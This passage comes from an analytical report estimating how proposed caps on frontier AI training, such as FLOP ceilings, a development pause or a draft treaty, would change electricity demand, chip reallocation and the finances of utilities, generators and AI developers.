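Scher and colleagues would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored group could not realistically exceed the ceiling. They would take only 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, however, so an unmonitored group could still do a run that needed approval.

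This rule applies to nearly all AI computing, including serving, but it would not require anyone to turn off a chip doing permitted work, so its immediate effect on electricity use would be close to zero. Companies might move small clusters into monitored buildings, which would change the load's location more than its size.

The coalition would look for unregistered chips partly by monitoring power consumption. That could reveal a frontier campus, but small clusters would be easy to hide in an office building. Sixteen H100s use only about 20 kilowatts, including their share of the building's overhead, which is roughly as much as 17 American homes. To find clusters that small, inspectors would have to rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

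A treaty could go further and require owners to dismantle existing chips. Scher and colleagues considered this because a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to preserve the use of current AI. A limit on the total number of chips, or on the power of AI data centers, would also affect serving as well as development, so calling it a training cap would be misleading, and estimates of its effect on electricity should not start from training's share.

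### The load above each limit

The table gives the computing above the limit on the day a rule takes effect. It uses late-2025 figures except for the six-week delay, which is based on GPT-6. "Yes" means the rule restricts an activity, even if little or none of the current load is above the limit.

| Rule | Experiments | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Serving | Share of AI computing above the limit | Electricity |
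|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact, as announced | No | No | No | No | 0% | 0 |
| Waiting period before use in research | No | No | No | No | 0% | 0 |
| Freeze at today's largest run | No | Yes | No | No | 0% | 0 |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | No | No | No | No | 0.6% | 0.15–0.23 TWh, once |
| Ceiling of 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No | 1–4% | 2–5 TWh a year |
| Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with no other rule | Only the largest | Yes | No | No | 2–6%, possibly more | 3–8 TWh a year, possibly more |
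| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 13–20% | 17–25 TWh a year |
| Pause on all frontier development | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 19–26% | 24–33 TWh a year |
| Full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | 26–35% | 34–49 TWh a year |
| Limit on all AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 100% | Up to 150 TWh a year |

The electricity column shows how much the affected chips use, which is the most a rule could save at the start. The saving would be smaller if companies used those chips for other work.

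Whether a cap covers experiments matters far more than its exact ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP adds one or two percentage points, while extending the cap from final training runs to all development adds about 20. A reader who finds only a FLOP number in a proposal should therefore check whether it also bans research or limits total computing before making an estimate.

For a cap that began in early 2027, the load in the rows that cover all development should be about 2.6 times as high, in line with the expected growth in frontier development. The rows for FLOP ceilings may rise much less, because GPT-6 probably needed no more electricity than Grok 4. Final runs have become a smaller part of development, unless companies are doing many more large runs.

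## Estimating how far electricity demand would fall

A training cap would free chips, but their owners would decide whether to switch them off. The fall in electricity demand therefore depends on what companies do with the freed chips and on how many data centers they no longer build. A simple formula combines the two:

> fall in demand = capped load × (1 − reallocation share) + growth in serving that no longer happens

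### What each term means

The capped load is the electricity that computing above the limit uses in a year. It is growing quickly, so any estimate needs a date. For a rule that stopped all frontier development, the capped load would be about 29 terawatt-hours a year at the late-2025 rate and 75 to 80 at the end-of-2026 rate.

The reallocation share is the fraction of the freed computing capacity that owners put to other uses, such as serving more customers, doing safety research or renting out the chips. Demand falls by the whole capped load if every freed chip stays off (a share of 0%), and by close to zero if every chip is reused (100%). Some saving may remain even at 100%, because chips can draw less power when serving customers than when training. If they average 75% of peak power in a final training run and 60% in serving, moving them to serving cuts their electricity use by a fifth.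 Moving chips from experiments would save less, because those chips already sit idle between jobs.

Lost serving growth is the extra electricity that serving would have used without the cap but now doesn't. Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts of chips for development and 100 for serving, and plans to add another 100 for serving at a new site next year. A cap stops all its development, and the developer moves those chips to serving, so the reallocation share is 100%. If it still builds the new site, its load reaches 300 megawatts, the same as without the cap. If it cancels the site because the freed chips are enough, its load stays at 200. Demand is then 100 megawatts lower than it would have been, but an analyst who checked only for idle chips would miss this reduction because every chip is in use.

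In the first months, almost all of any fall in demand would come from idle chips, because companies have already ordered the next year's capacity. After two or three years, changes in how much capacity companies build would matter more.

### Why freed chips would mostly stay busy at first

Idle chips are expensive, which discourages companies from pausing a run and would also discourage owners from switching off chips freed by a cap. An H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, rented for about $6.50 an hour in late November 2026, a price implied by 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news item on research by SemiAnalysis. If an H200 uses as much electricity as an H100, powering it costs about 9 cents an hour. Rents would have to fall by more than 98% before switching it off saved the owner money, ignoring small costs such as repairs.

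Contracts strengthen the incentive. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that pays for leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes bills that may remain due even if it uses less capacity than expected. A developer with such commitments would rather sell computing cheaply than leave it idle.

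Whether it could find enough buyers depends on how scarce computing is. Rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. The price of renting Nvidia's B200 then rose by 40% in the three months to early December, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour, according to figures from the price-index company Ornn cited in a Chinese market report, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise.

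Anthropic's accounts also indicate that it had no spare chips, since it paid high prices for short-term computing in the third quarter. This computing came to $5 billion, about half of Anthropic's computing bill. According to the amended prospectus, it cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The expense was one of the two main reasons that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

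Anthropic also rationed its users to move demand to hours when it had more capacity. Subscribers used up their allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

Limits on subscribers' use are better evidence than high rents that chips freed by a training cap would be reallocated to customers. Rents reflect demand from everyone, including researchers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the 30% rise in rents, and about 60% of their computing goes to development, so a broad cap would remove some of the demand that made computing scarce. The reported figures also don't show how much of Anthropic's short-term computing went to customers. The limits show that subscribers wanted more from existing models than the company could supply,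 at least for six hours a day. Freed chips would be busy during those hours and less busy at night.

### How much extra capacity customers could absorb

In November 2026, the five frontier developers were probably using about 17 million H100-equivalents: 7 million for serving, 1 million for final training runs and 9 million for other development. A cap that stopped only the final runs would free enough chips to increase serving capacity by about 14%. Stopping all development, including the final runs, would free enough to multiply it by 2.4.

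Epoch AI's growth rates give a rough idea of how long customers would take to use that capacity at current prices. Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, but each year a given amount of computing does about 1.8 times as much work as the year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6, the growth in agent capacity divided by the growth in raw computing). The number of chips needed for serving therefore grows about 5.6-fold a year.

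| What the cap stops | Extra serving capacity | Time to fill it, no new chips | Time to fill it, chip stock growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 14% | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| All frontier development | 140% | 6 months | 14 months |

These times are probably too short if the cap itself slows demand growth, because demand for tokens has grown while models were improving. They are too long if developers are already turning customers away, or if they cut prices to fill the chips sooner.

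EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives some evidence of how customers respond to lower prices. It reports that the average price per token, weighted by use, fell by 39% from October to November, while spending rose by 8%. If use would have grown by 21% anyway, the monthly rate that gives tenfold growth in a year, lower prices raised it by about a further 48%. At that rate of response, prices would have to fall by about two thirds for customers to use 2.4 times as many tokens.

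One month is very weak evidence. The average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if no company cuts its prices. But the calculation suggests that lower prices could create enough demand to use the freed chips, and that the chips would still be worth running. An H200 that rented for a third of its November price would still earn more than 20 times the cost of its electricity. Rents might not fall that far, since token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026 (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

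The first signs that the shortage might be easing appeared in late November. SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Parekh (2026) adds in *AI*, a newsletter post on SpaceX's rentals, that curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free more capacity.

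This is not yet a glut. SpaceX's new price roughly matches what its largest customers pay and is still above Ornn's average for the B200. The H200s give more reason to doubt that computing could be easily reallocated. They make up little more than 0.1% of the world's AI computing, yet SpaceX is offering a large discount to find customers for them. Stopping all frontier development would free about 200 times as much computing at once.

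Under a cap on final runs, the reallocation share would most likely be near 100% within a few months. It would probably also be high under a pause on all development, but only after a steep fall in prices and several months of adjustment.

### When freed chips would stand idle

Unsuitable hardware is a smaller obstacle to switching a training cluster to serving than it may seem. The cluster's network is faster than most serving needs, which is wasteful but does no harm. Chips that suit one company poorly can also be valuable to another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays between Colossus 1, in Memphis, and its other data centers. But Anthropic may also use the site for development, which weakens the deal as evidence that a training cluster can switch to serving.

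Older chips can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. On rented chips, the cost falls to between 12 and 35 cents per million output tokens, assuming the chips are always busy. At a quarter of full use, the same tokens would cost roughly four times as much, so a buyer needs steady demand before taking over a large cluster.

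The location of the freed chips is rarely a problem unless a customer's rules require processing in a particular country. Most of the chips would be in the United States, so they could not easily serve a European hospital or a foreign ministry with such a rule.

The owner of a site can lose its tenant at short notice. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX can use the same computing for its own AI, such as training Grok 5. Under a cap on all development, Anthropic might return the chips, and SpaceX would not be allowed to train on them either. SpaceX would then need new customers, and the site's electricity use could fall until it found them.

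Weak demand is the most serious risk, because it would affect every site at once. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. Falling prices would restore some demand, but buyers would also need to find useful work for the models. If they couldn't, the industry would have more chips than it needed, and owners would switch off the oldest and least efficient ones first.

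### The case that a cap would slow building

A cap in early 2027 would come too late to change most of the data centers that companies open that year or in early 2028, because they contract so far ahead. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Those contracts would support some construction even under a cap, although Anthropic can cancel part of them. Investors would have to decide whether today's models justify building more data centers than the contracts require.

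Anthropic's sales suggest that better models create demand. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) link the company's success in 2026 to the rapid spread of Claude Code, its programming agent. They expect Anthropic to invest in new models that extend its lead. Earlier models could write code but were much less able to finish a long task without help. A training cap at the 2024 level would have prevented some of that demand, and a cap today might prevent the next similar product.

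Investors are also paying for models that don't exist yet. The five largest technology companies will spend a projected $777 billion on capital investment in 2026, and market forecasts exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027, according to *a16z State of Markets II* (2026), a set of charts from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brookhart and colleagues put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July, about an eighth of the 2026 investment. The comparison is imperfect because the five companies also build for advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Even so, current sales of frontier models could not justify that much spending unless investors expected sales to grow a lot.

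Lenders may react to a cap sooner than the technology companies do. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on most of its debt, but buyers of the bonds that fund its next data centers want 15% to 16%. The higher rate adds $80 million to $90 million a year in interest on each billion dollars borrowed. A cap that made future demand look weaker could raise such rates further. The chip seller Nvidia already supports its cloud customers with up to $118 billion of guarantees, 中财网 reports, so some construction depends on its willingness to take that risk.

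Lower rents would discourage companies from building new capacity even if they kept every freed chip busy. At the rents of early December 2026, a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months. If rents fell by two thirds, that would take about 27 months, which might still be worthwhile for a company that borrows at 7% but would be much less attractive to one that borrows at 15%. A high reallocation share can therefore come with a large loss of serving growth, because new chips have to compete with the freed ones.

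### The case that serving would fill the gap

People may be using only a small part of what existing models can do. In the a16z charts, 69% of S&P 500 companies have adopted AI, but only 2% publish a measure of its use that they track over time. a16z calls adoption broad but shallow. This is weak evidence of unused value, because a company can use AI heavily without publishing statistics, and a16z invests in the industry. Sevilla and colleagues note that ChatGPT had close to a billion users in January 2026, while about six billion people use the internet.

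Growth in use among existing customers is more convincing. The a16z charts also show that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, rose about 27-fold in a year, with agents accounting for a growing share. OpenRouter covers only a small and technically skilled part of the market, but the increase shows how quickly use can grow without a similar rise in the number of people, because one agent can process as much text as a great many conversations. Companies need time to connect agents to their files, change their procedures and learn which tasks they can trust them with, and they could continue this work under a training cap.

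The strongest evidence against this view is the slowdown in spending. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the data EconoTimes reported, monthly spending growth fell from 40% in October to 8% in November. Rapid growth always slows eventually, and at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year. But if spending levels off while new models are still appearing, it is hard to be confident that it would keep growing without them.

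Competition between companies can make demand seem more dependent on new models than it is. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and Google had arguably surpassed it within three. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that a company has to make its money from a model before users move to something better. But those users kept using AI from other suppliers. Under an international cap that applied to every developer, they would have no better model to switch to, and a model could keep earning money for longer.

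That could make serving more profitable. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion of gross profit during GPT-5's four months and had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before its release. At the same rate of profit, the company would have recovered that spending in ten months. A cap could give it that much time and also reduce the cost of the next model, leaving more money for serving capacity. The gain would be smaller if companies with equally good models competed mainly on price.

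The shortage of electricity also makes a large fall less likely. Partners at a16z expect new data centers to need about 44 gigawatts by 2028 while grids add only about 25, according to 董 in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*. If those figures are right, companies could cancel 19 gigawatts of planned data centers before any of the new supply went unused. A cap would first shorten the queue for grid connections. Investors in AI infrastructure benefit from talk of shortages, so the 19-gigawatt gap may be overstated, but the IEA also expects scarce equipment and connections to limit growth.

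Electricity use would keep growing even if a cap stopped investment from growing. AI-focused data centers used about 52 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in the year before. If their use rose by the same amount every year through 2030, it would reach about 415 terawatt-hours, nearly 2.7 times the 2025 level.

### Four illustrations for 2030

If AI accounts for three quarters of the growth in the IEA's latest projection, AI-focused data centers will use about 540 terawatt-hours in 2030, an increase of 385 from 2025. The cases below apply the late-2025 shares of AI computing to that increase: 2% to 6% for final training runs and 19% to 26% for all frontier development. They illustrate how the formula works and are not forecasts.

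| Illustration | Fall in 2030 demand (TWh) | Average power (GW) | AI-focused data centers in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reallocation | Near 0 | Near 0 | About 540 |
| Final runs removed | 8–23 | 1–3 | 517–532 |
| All frontier development removed | 75–100 | 9–11 | 440–465 |
| All frontier development removed and a third of serving growth lost | 170–200 | 19–23 | 340–370 |

Under **full reallocation**, other users take all the capacity that would have gone to capped training, and companies build as much as they would have without the cap. If serving draws a fifth less power than the training it replaces, a cap on final runs alone would reduce demand by 2 to 5 terawatt-hours. With the same difference in power, a cap on all development would save 15 to 20 terawatt-hours, but that is probably too high because experiments are a less steady load than final runs. This illustration fits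 a world where electricity and chips stay scarce until 2030.

**Final runs removed.** This case assumes that nobody else uses the freed capacity and that serving grows as projected. Demand would then fall by 2% to 6% of 385 terawatt-hours, or 8 to 23 terawatt-hours. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold, because a market with growing demand should easily absorb so little capacity. The range is more useful as an upper limit for a cap that covers only final runs and has no effect on other construction. It would be too low if final runs took a larger share of computing by 2030, as EPRI's forecast for the largest runs implies.

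Removing all frontier development would cut electricity demand by 73 to 100 terawatt-hours, which is 19% to 26% of 385 terawatt-hours. Most of the chips don't exist yet, so by 2030 the reduction would come mainly from companies never installing them. This illustration describes a moderate outcome, in which developers cancel the capacity they had planned for research but continue serving models to users as projected.

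**Development removed and serving slowed.** Excluding development, the projected increase is 285 to 312 terawatt-hours. Cutting that by a third saves 95 to 104, and removing the 73 to 100 from development brings the total reduction to 177 to 195, or about 170 to 200. Serving and other computing would still grow by about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what they added in 2025. Because building was faster in 2026, a cap that began in 2027 would have to push growth below the 2025 pace to achieve this reduction by 2030.

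In that last calculation, "serving" includes everything other than frontier development, such as other companies' training. If serving itself uses only 47% to 60% of AI's electricity, losing a third of its growth saves 60 to 77 terawatt-hours, and the total saving is about 135 to 175 terawatt-hours.

The table covers only the increase after 2025. A rule that also shut down the development already under way in 2025, and left those chips idle, would save another 29 to 40 terawatt-hours a year. Removing all development would then cut demand by 103 to 140 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 75 to 100 under a freeze that let companies continue at their 2025 level.

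Using the shares from late 2025 could also understate the effect. The five frontier developers had 38% of the world's AI computing then, but they are probably taking 46% to 54% of the capacity added in 2026. If they took that much of the growth to 2030 and used 60% of it for development, removing development would save 106 to 125 terawatt-hours. If they used 50%, it would save 89 to 104 terawatt-hours. The choice of projection matters less, since using the IEA's lower figure of 465 terawatt-hours for AI in 2030 shrinks every result by about a fifth.

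### The assumption that matters most

The result depends most on how much people would use AI models that had stopped improving. If they used them a lot, customers would take up the freed chips and companies would keep building data centers. If not, chips would sit idle and companies would cancel data centers, so both parts of the formula would rise together. The next table uses the central estimate that frontier development takes 23% of AI computing.

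| Serving growth lost | 100% reallocated | 50% reallocated | 0% reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 TWh | 45 TWh | 90 TWh |
| A tenth | 30 TWh | 75 TWh | 120 TWh |
| A third | 100 TWh | 145 TWh | 190 TWh |

The estimate changes by 90 terawatt-hours across a row and by 100 from the top to the bottom of a column. Varying development's share of AI computing across its uncertainty range, 19% to 26%, changes it by only 27. Better chip counts would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. It would help more to know how much customers increase their use when prices fall, or whether they keep using a model more heavily after a better one appears elsewhere.

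In the bottom left corner, every freed chip is busy, yet demand in 2030 is 100 terawatt-hours lower than it would have been without the cap, because those chips replace new ones or because customers stop asking for more computing. A utility that saw full data centers in the first year of a cap could wrongly conclude that its demand forecast for 2030 would still hold.

The scarcity in 2026 supports the top left of the table for the first year, whatever the cap covers. If a cap on final runs lasted until 2030, the fall would probably stay near zero. The effect of a pause on all development for that long is much harder to judge. The middle of the table, about 75 terawatt-hours, is a reasonable planning figure, since customers would use some of the freed capacity and some planned construction would not happen. Planners who use it should also test their plans against falls of 0 and 190 terawatt-hours.

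## Which energy companies and host regions would lose

Under the central planning figure, a pause on all frontier development would cut electricity demand in 2030 by about 75 terawatt-hours. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity sellers would lose about $5.3 billion in annual sales, or $13.3 billion if demand fell by 190 terawatt-hours. A landlord with a signed lease might lose nothing for years, but a generator whose share price assumes rapid growth could lose a fifth of its market value on the day governments announced the cap.

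How much an energy company or host region could lose from a training cap depends on whether its income comes from electricity that data centers use now, from payments they owe regardless of use, or from growth that investors expect.

| Party | Main source of income | Likely effect in the first year | Likely effect by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utility | Rates that a state commission approves | Small | Less new construction to profit from |
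| Independent generator | Market prices and supply contracts | Share price falls | Lower prices as contracts end |
| Gas supplier to an on-site plant | Fuel the plant burns | Sales fall with the load | Depends on new users for the site |
| Turbine maker | Signed orders, then new ones | Share price falls | Fewer new orders |
| Reactor developer | Orders it hopes to win | Share price falls, funding gets harder | Delayed or canceled projects |
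| Data center landlord | Rent under contract | Small if the tenant can pay | Empty space when leases end |
| Host region | Taxes, construction, local power sales | Less construction | Smaller tax base |

The table assumes a pause on all frontier development. A cap on final training runs alone would hardly affect any of these parties, because other users would probably take over the freed chips within months.

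### Utilities, generators and equipment makers

A state commission sets a regulated utility's rates so that the utility can recover its costs and earn a profit on what it builds. Lower sales therefore do little immediate harm to its shareholders. The larger risk falls on its other customers, who may have to pay for power lines and plants that a data center no longer needs. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for a data center and recovers the money at $10 million a year for 30 years. If the data center has promised minimum payments for only ten years, the utility still has $200 million to recover when the promise ends.

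Several states and companies are trying to keep such costs away from households. Development Docket (2026) reports that a settlement in Ohio introduces a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers. Some utilities use a separate company, which Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* calls a GenCo. It owns the power plants built for one large customer and sells their output to the utility, which resells it to that customer. Ordinary customers then don't finance the plants, and if the data center closes, the GenCo's owners and lenders bear the loss. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that the White House and Congress both took up measures with the same aim in July 2026. If these protections spread, investors would bear more of a cap's cost and households would bear less.

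No commission guarantees a profit to independent generators such as Vistra and Constellation. They sell electricity at market prices or under contracts, and in some regions they also receive capacity payments for promising that a plant will be available in a future year. *The AI Boom Has a Power Problem* (South, 2026) reports that capacity prices on the PJM grid have reached their ceiling in three auctions in a row. Buyers would have paid more than the ceiling allowed, so losing the first few gigawatts of demand in PJM might not reduce generators' capacity payments. A larger fall in demand would lower prices in later auctions, and other customers would gain what the generators lost.

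A turbine maker earns money when it delivers a machine, so it isn't directly harmed if the customer later leaves the machine idle. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. The buyer's identity is less certain than that headline implies, because the Financial Times reported the deal but the adviser on it did not name the buyer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers*, 2026). Under a training cap, the seller would mainly lose the next order. Gas turbines are scarce, so a maker could probably offer a canceled customer's place in the queue to someone else, at least for the first year or two.

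Reactor developers have the least protection. Oklo, which designs small reactors, announced a 20-year deal with a data center developer in December 2024, according to Utility Dive. A reactor earns nothing from such a deal until it runs. A cap that ended in 2030 might expire before many of these reactors were due to open, but it could still hurt the developers, because they have to raise money now from investors who expect AI companies to buy the electricity later.

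### What Anthropic has promised to pay

As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) took these figures from the prospectus. The leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic also had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments, with terms of one to 20 years.

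Published totals for these promises range from under $500 billion to over $900 billion because the filing's measures overlap and each writer chose different ones. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. EconoTimes reported $900.9 billion in purchases and leases as of September. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates a $417 billion commitment to December 31, 2025. That date is probably a mistake, because the filing's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that day.

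The figures for the largest suppliers agree more closely. Kahn puts the commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion or more. Subtracting the SpaceX deals, which Forlini values at up to $120.5 billion, leaves about $269 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives $276.2 billion for the other three, based on the amended filing.

Anthropic owes that $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. This matters for a cap that begins in 2027 because about two thirds of the capacity Anthropic plans to have in 2028 will not exist at the end of 2026. According to Parekh, Anthropic plans to go from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. A developer with a half-finished building has a signed lease but is not yet collecting rent. If a cap made lenders reluctant to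 finance construction, the developer might be unable to finish the building and would then never collect any.

Power contracts also outlast the chips they supply. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, while some of its power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years. If such a site opens in 2028, the first chip lease ends in 2033 but the power arrangement runs until 2048, so Anthropic, or whoever takes over the site, has to find a use for the electricity for another 15 years. Global Data Center Hub points out that a chip lessor can take back the chips if the tenant stops paying, but the owner of a gas plant built for one customer has no such fallback.

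Even under long contracts, some income depends on use. At some planned sites with their own gas plants, Anthropic must make fixed payments for computing and also pay for fuel, with no upper limit. If half the chips there went idle, the landlord would still receive the fixed payments, but the plant would burn less gas, so the gas supplier's sales would fall at once.

Lenders have far more at stake than electricity sellers. Epoch AI reports that investors lent $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic is leasing for five years. Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt, and the other $4.5 billion depends more directly on Anthropic. A gigawatt of computers uses about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year, assuming a facility overhead of 1.2 and an average draw of 70%. That electricity would cost $515 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years, which is less than a thirteenth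 of the loan. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power contract, enough to pay for about a year of electricity for a gigawatt of computers.

All these protections depend on Anthropic's ability to pay. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, while its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year. Current sales would not cover its commitments even if it spent nothing on staff, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that revenue has to grow rapidly. It can use money from its November share sale to help cover the shortfall, and it can cancel part of what it owes. But if a cap stopped revenue from growing, a contract that looked like guaranteed income in 2026 could be in renegotiation by 2029. Companies that sell directly to Amazon, Google or Microsoft would be safer, because those customers have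 other businesses to pay from.

### The DeepSeek share falls

January 27, 2025 was an unplanned test of what would happen to power companies if AI needed less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that competed with American ones but cost much less to make and run. Nobody changed a power contract or switched off a data center that day, so any fall in share prices had to come from expectations about future demand.

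Good (2025) lists the share price falls among independent generators, and Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* compares them with regulated utilities. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* covers the European equipment makers.

| Company | Main business | Change on January 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Independent generator | –28% |
| Talen Energy | Independent generator | –21.6% |
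| GE Vernova | Turbines and grid equipment | –21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Independent generator, mostly nuclear | –20.8% |
| TransAlta | Canadian generator | –20.6% |
| Siemens Energy | Turbines and grid equipment | –20% |
| Oklo, NuScale | Reactor development | More than –20% |
| Capital Power | Canadian generator | –17% |
| NRG Energy | Generator and retailer | –13.2% |
| Schneider Electric | Electrical equipment | –9% |
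| Legrand | Electrical equipment | –7% |
| Public Service Enterprise Group | Regulated utility with nuclear plants | –6.8% |
| Southern, Duke Energy, American Electric Power | Regulated utilities | Rose |

Morningstar's index of all US utilities fell by only 3.6%. The difference makes sense if expected growth accounts for much more of a generator's share price than of a regulated utility's. If investors halve their estimate of the value of future growth, shares in a company that gets half its value from growth fall by 25%, while shares in one that gets a tenth of its value from growth fall by 5%, which other news can easily outweigh.

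The generators also had a lot to lose because their shares had risen so much. Vistra was the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024, and Constellation was tenth (Fortune, 2025). Even after the fall, Vistra and Talen shares traded at more than twice their price a year earlier, and Constellation's were up about 127%, according to Utility Dive.

The next day, Vistra rose by more than 4% and GE Vernova by nearly 4%, while Constellation was flat at midday, according to Yahoo Finance's *AI power stocks attempt rebound as DeepSeek release casts 'uncertainty' over industry*. Even after this rise, Vistra, which had fallen 28%, was about 25% below its price before the weekend. The fear behind the fall proved wrong for that year, as AI's electricity use grew by half.

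The losses from a training cap could follow a similar order, with reactor developers, turbine makers and independent generators losing the most and regulated utilities the least. The drop in share prices after DeepSeek is a much weaker guide to how large those losses would be. DeepSeek's efficiency affected serving as well as training, so investors were reacting to a possible fall in all of AI's electricity use. A cap would directly restrict only development, which takes less than a quarter of AI computing. Investors also had only one morning to react to DeepSeek, but governments would negotiate a cap for months, and share prices would adjust along the way.

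A cap could be worse in one respect, because developers responded to cheaper methods by training better models and could not do that under a cap. A surprise announcement of a long pause on all development could therefore plausibly cut the generators' share prices by 20% again, but a cap on final runs should do much less harm once investors understood how little electricity those runs use.

### Power shares in late 2026

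Investors still treat independent generators partly as a bet on AI. Constellation's shares surged in October 2026 when Google agreed to a deal to get more electricity from Constellation's existing reactors, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Up After Constellation, Google Deal* (2026). On November 17 they fell by more than 3.5% as traders waited for Nvidia's results and Anthropic's stock market debut, which Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) describes as tests of the AI boom. Interest rates also affect share prices, and their rise was part of the reason utilities as a group were well down for the year in October.

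Anthropic's announcement on November 30 that it would delay its next pretraining run was the nearest thing so far to news of a training cap. 金融界's *Anthropic下一代AI模型训练延至2027年1月，首席执行官呼吁立法监管* (2026), an automated Chinese market brief, reports that Nasdaq 100 futures quickly gave up part of their gains and that the premarket rise in Anthropic's shares narrowed to 3.8%. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the shares then opened about 7% higher. Neither article mentions a reaction among power companies.

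Power investors had little reason to react. The delay affects at most 0.23 terawatt-hours of electricity before January, worth about $16 million, and Anthropic still owes its suppliers the same amounts. Anthropic's rising share price does not show that investors would welcome a cap. Rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption circulated that weekend and may have raised the price. Anthropic can also end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, which it could not do with a cap.

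### Customers waiting for power

Where electricity is in short supply, other customers would buy the power that a training cap freed. PJM planned an emergency auction for September 2026 after falling short of its target for spare generating capacity, according to Utility Dive's *PJM delays backstop auction* (2026). If a training campus there closed, generators would probably keep running at much the same level.

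Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up utilities' forecasts and projects that US peak demand will grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, with about 90 gigawatts coming from data centers and 76 from other sources. A fall of 75 terawatt-hours a year corresponds to about 12 gigawatts of data centers running at 70% of capacity, and a fall of 190 terawatt-hours to about 31. Even if the larger fall took place entirely in the United States, the growth from other sources would be more than twice as large.

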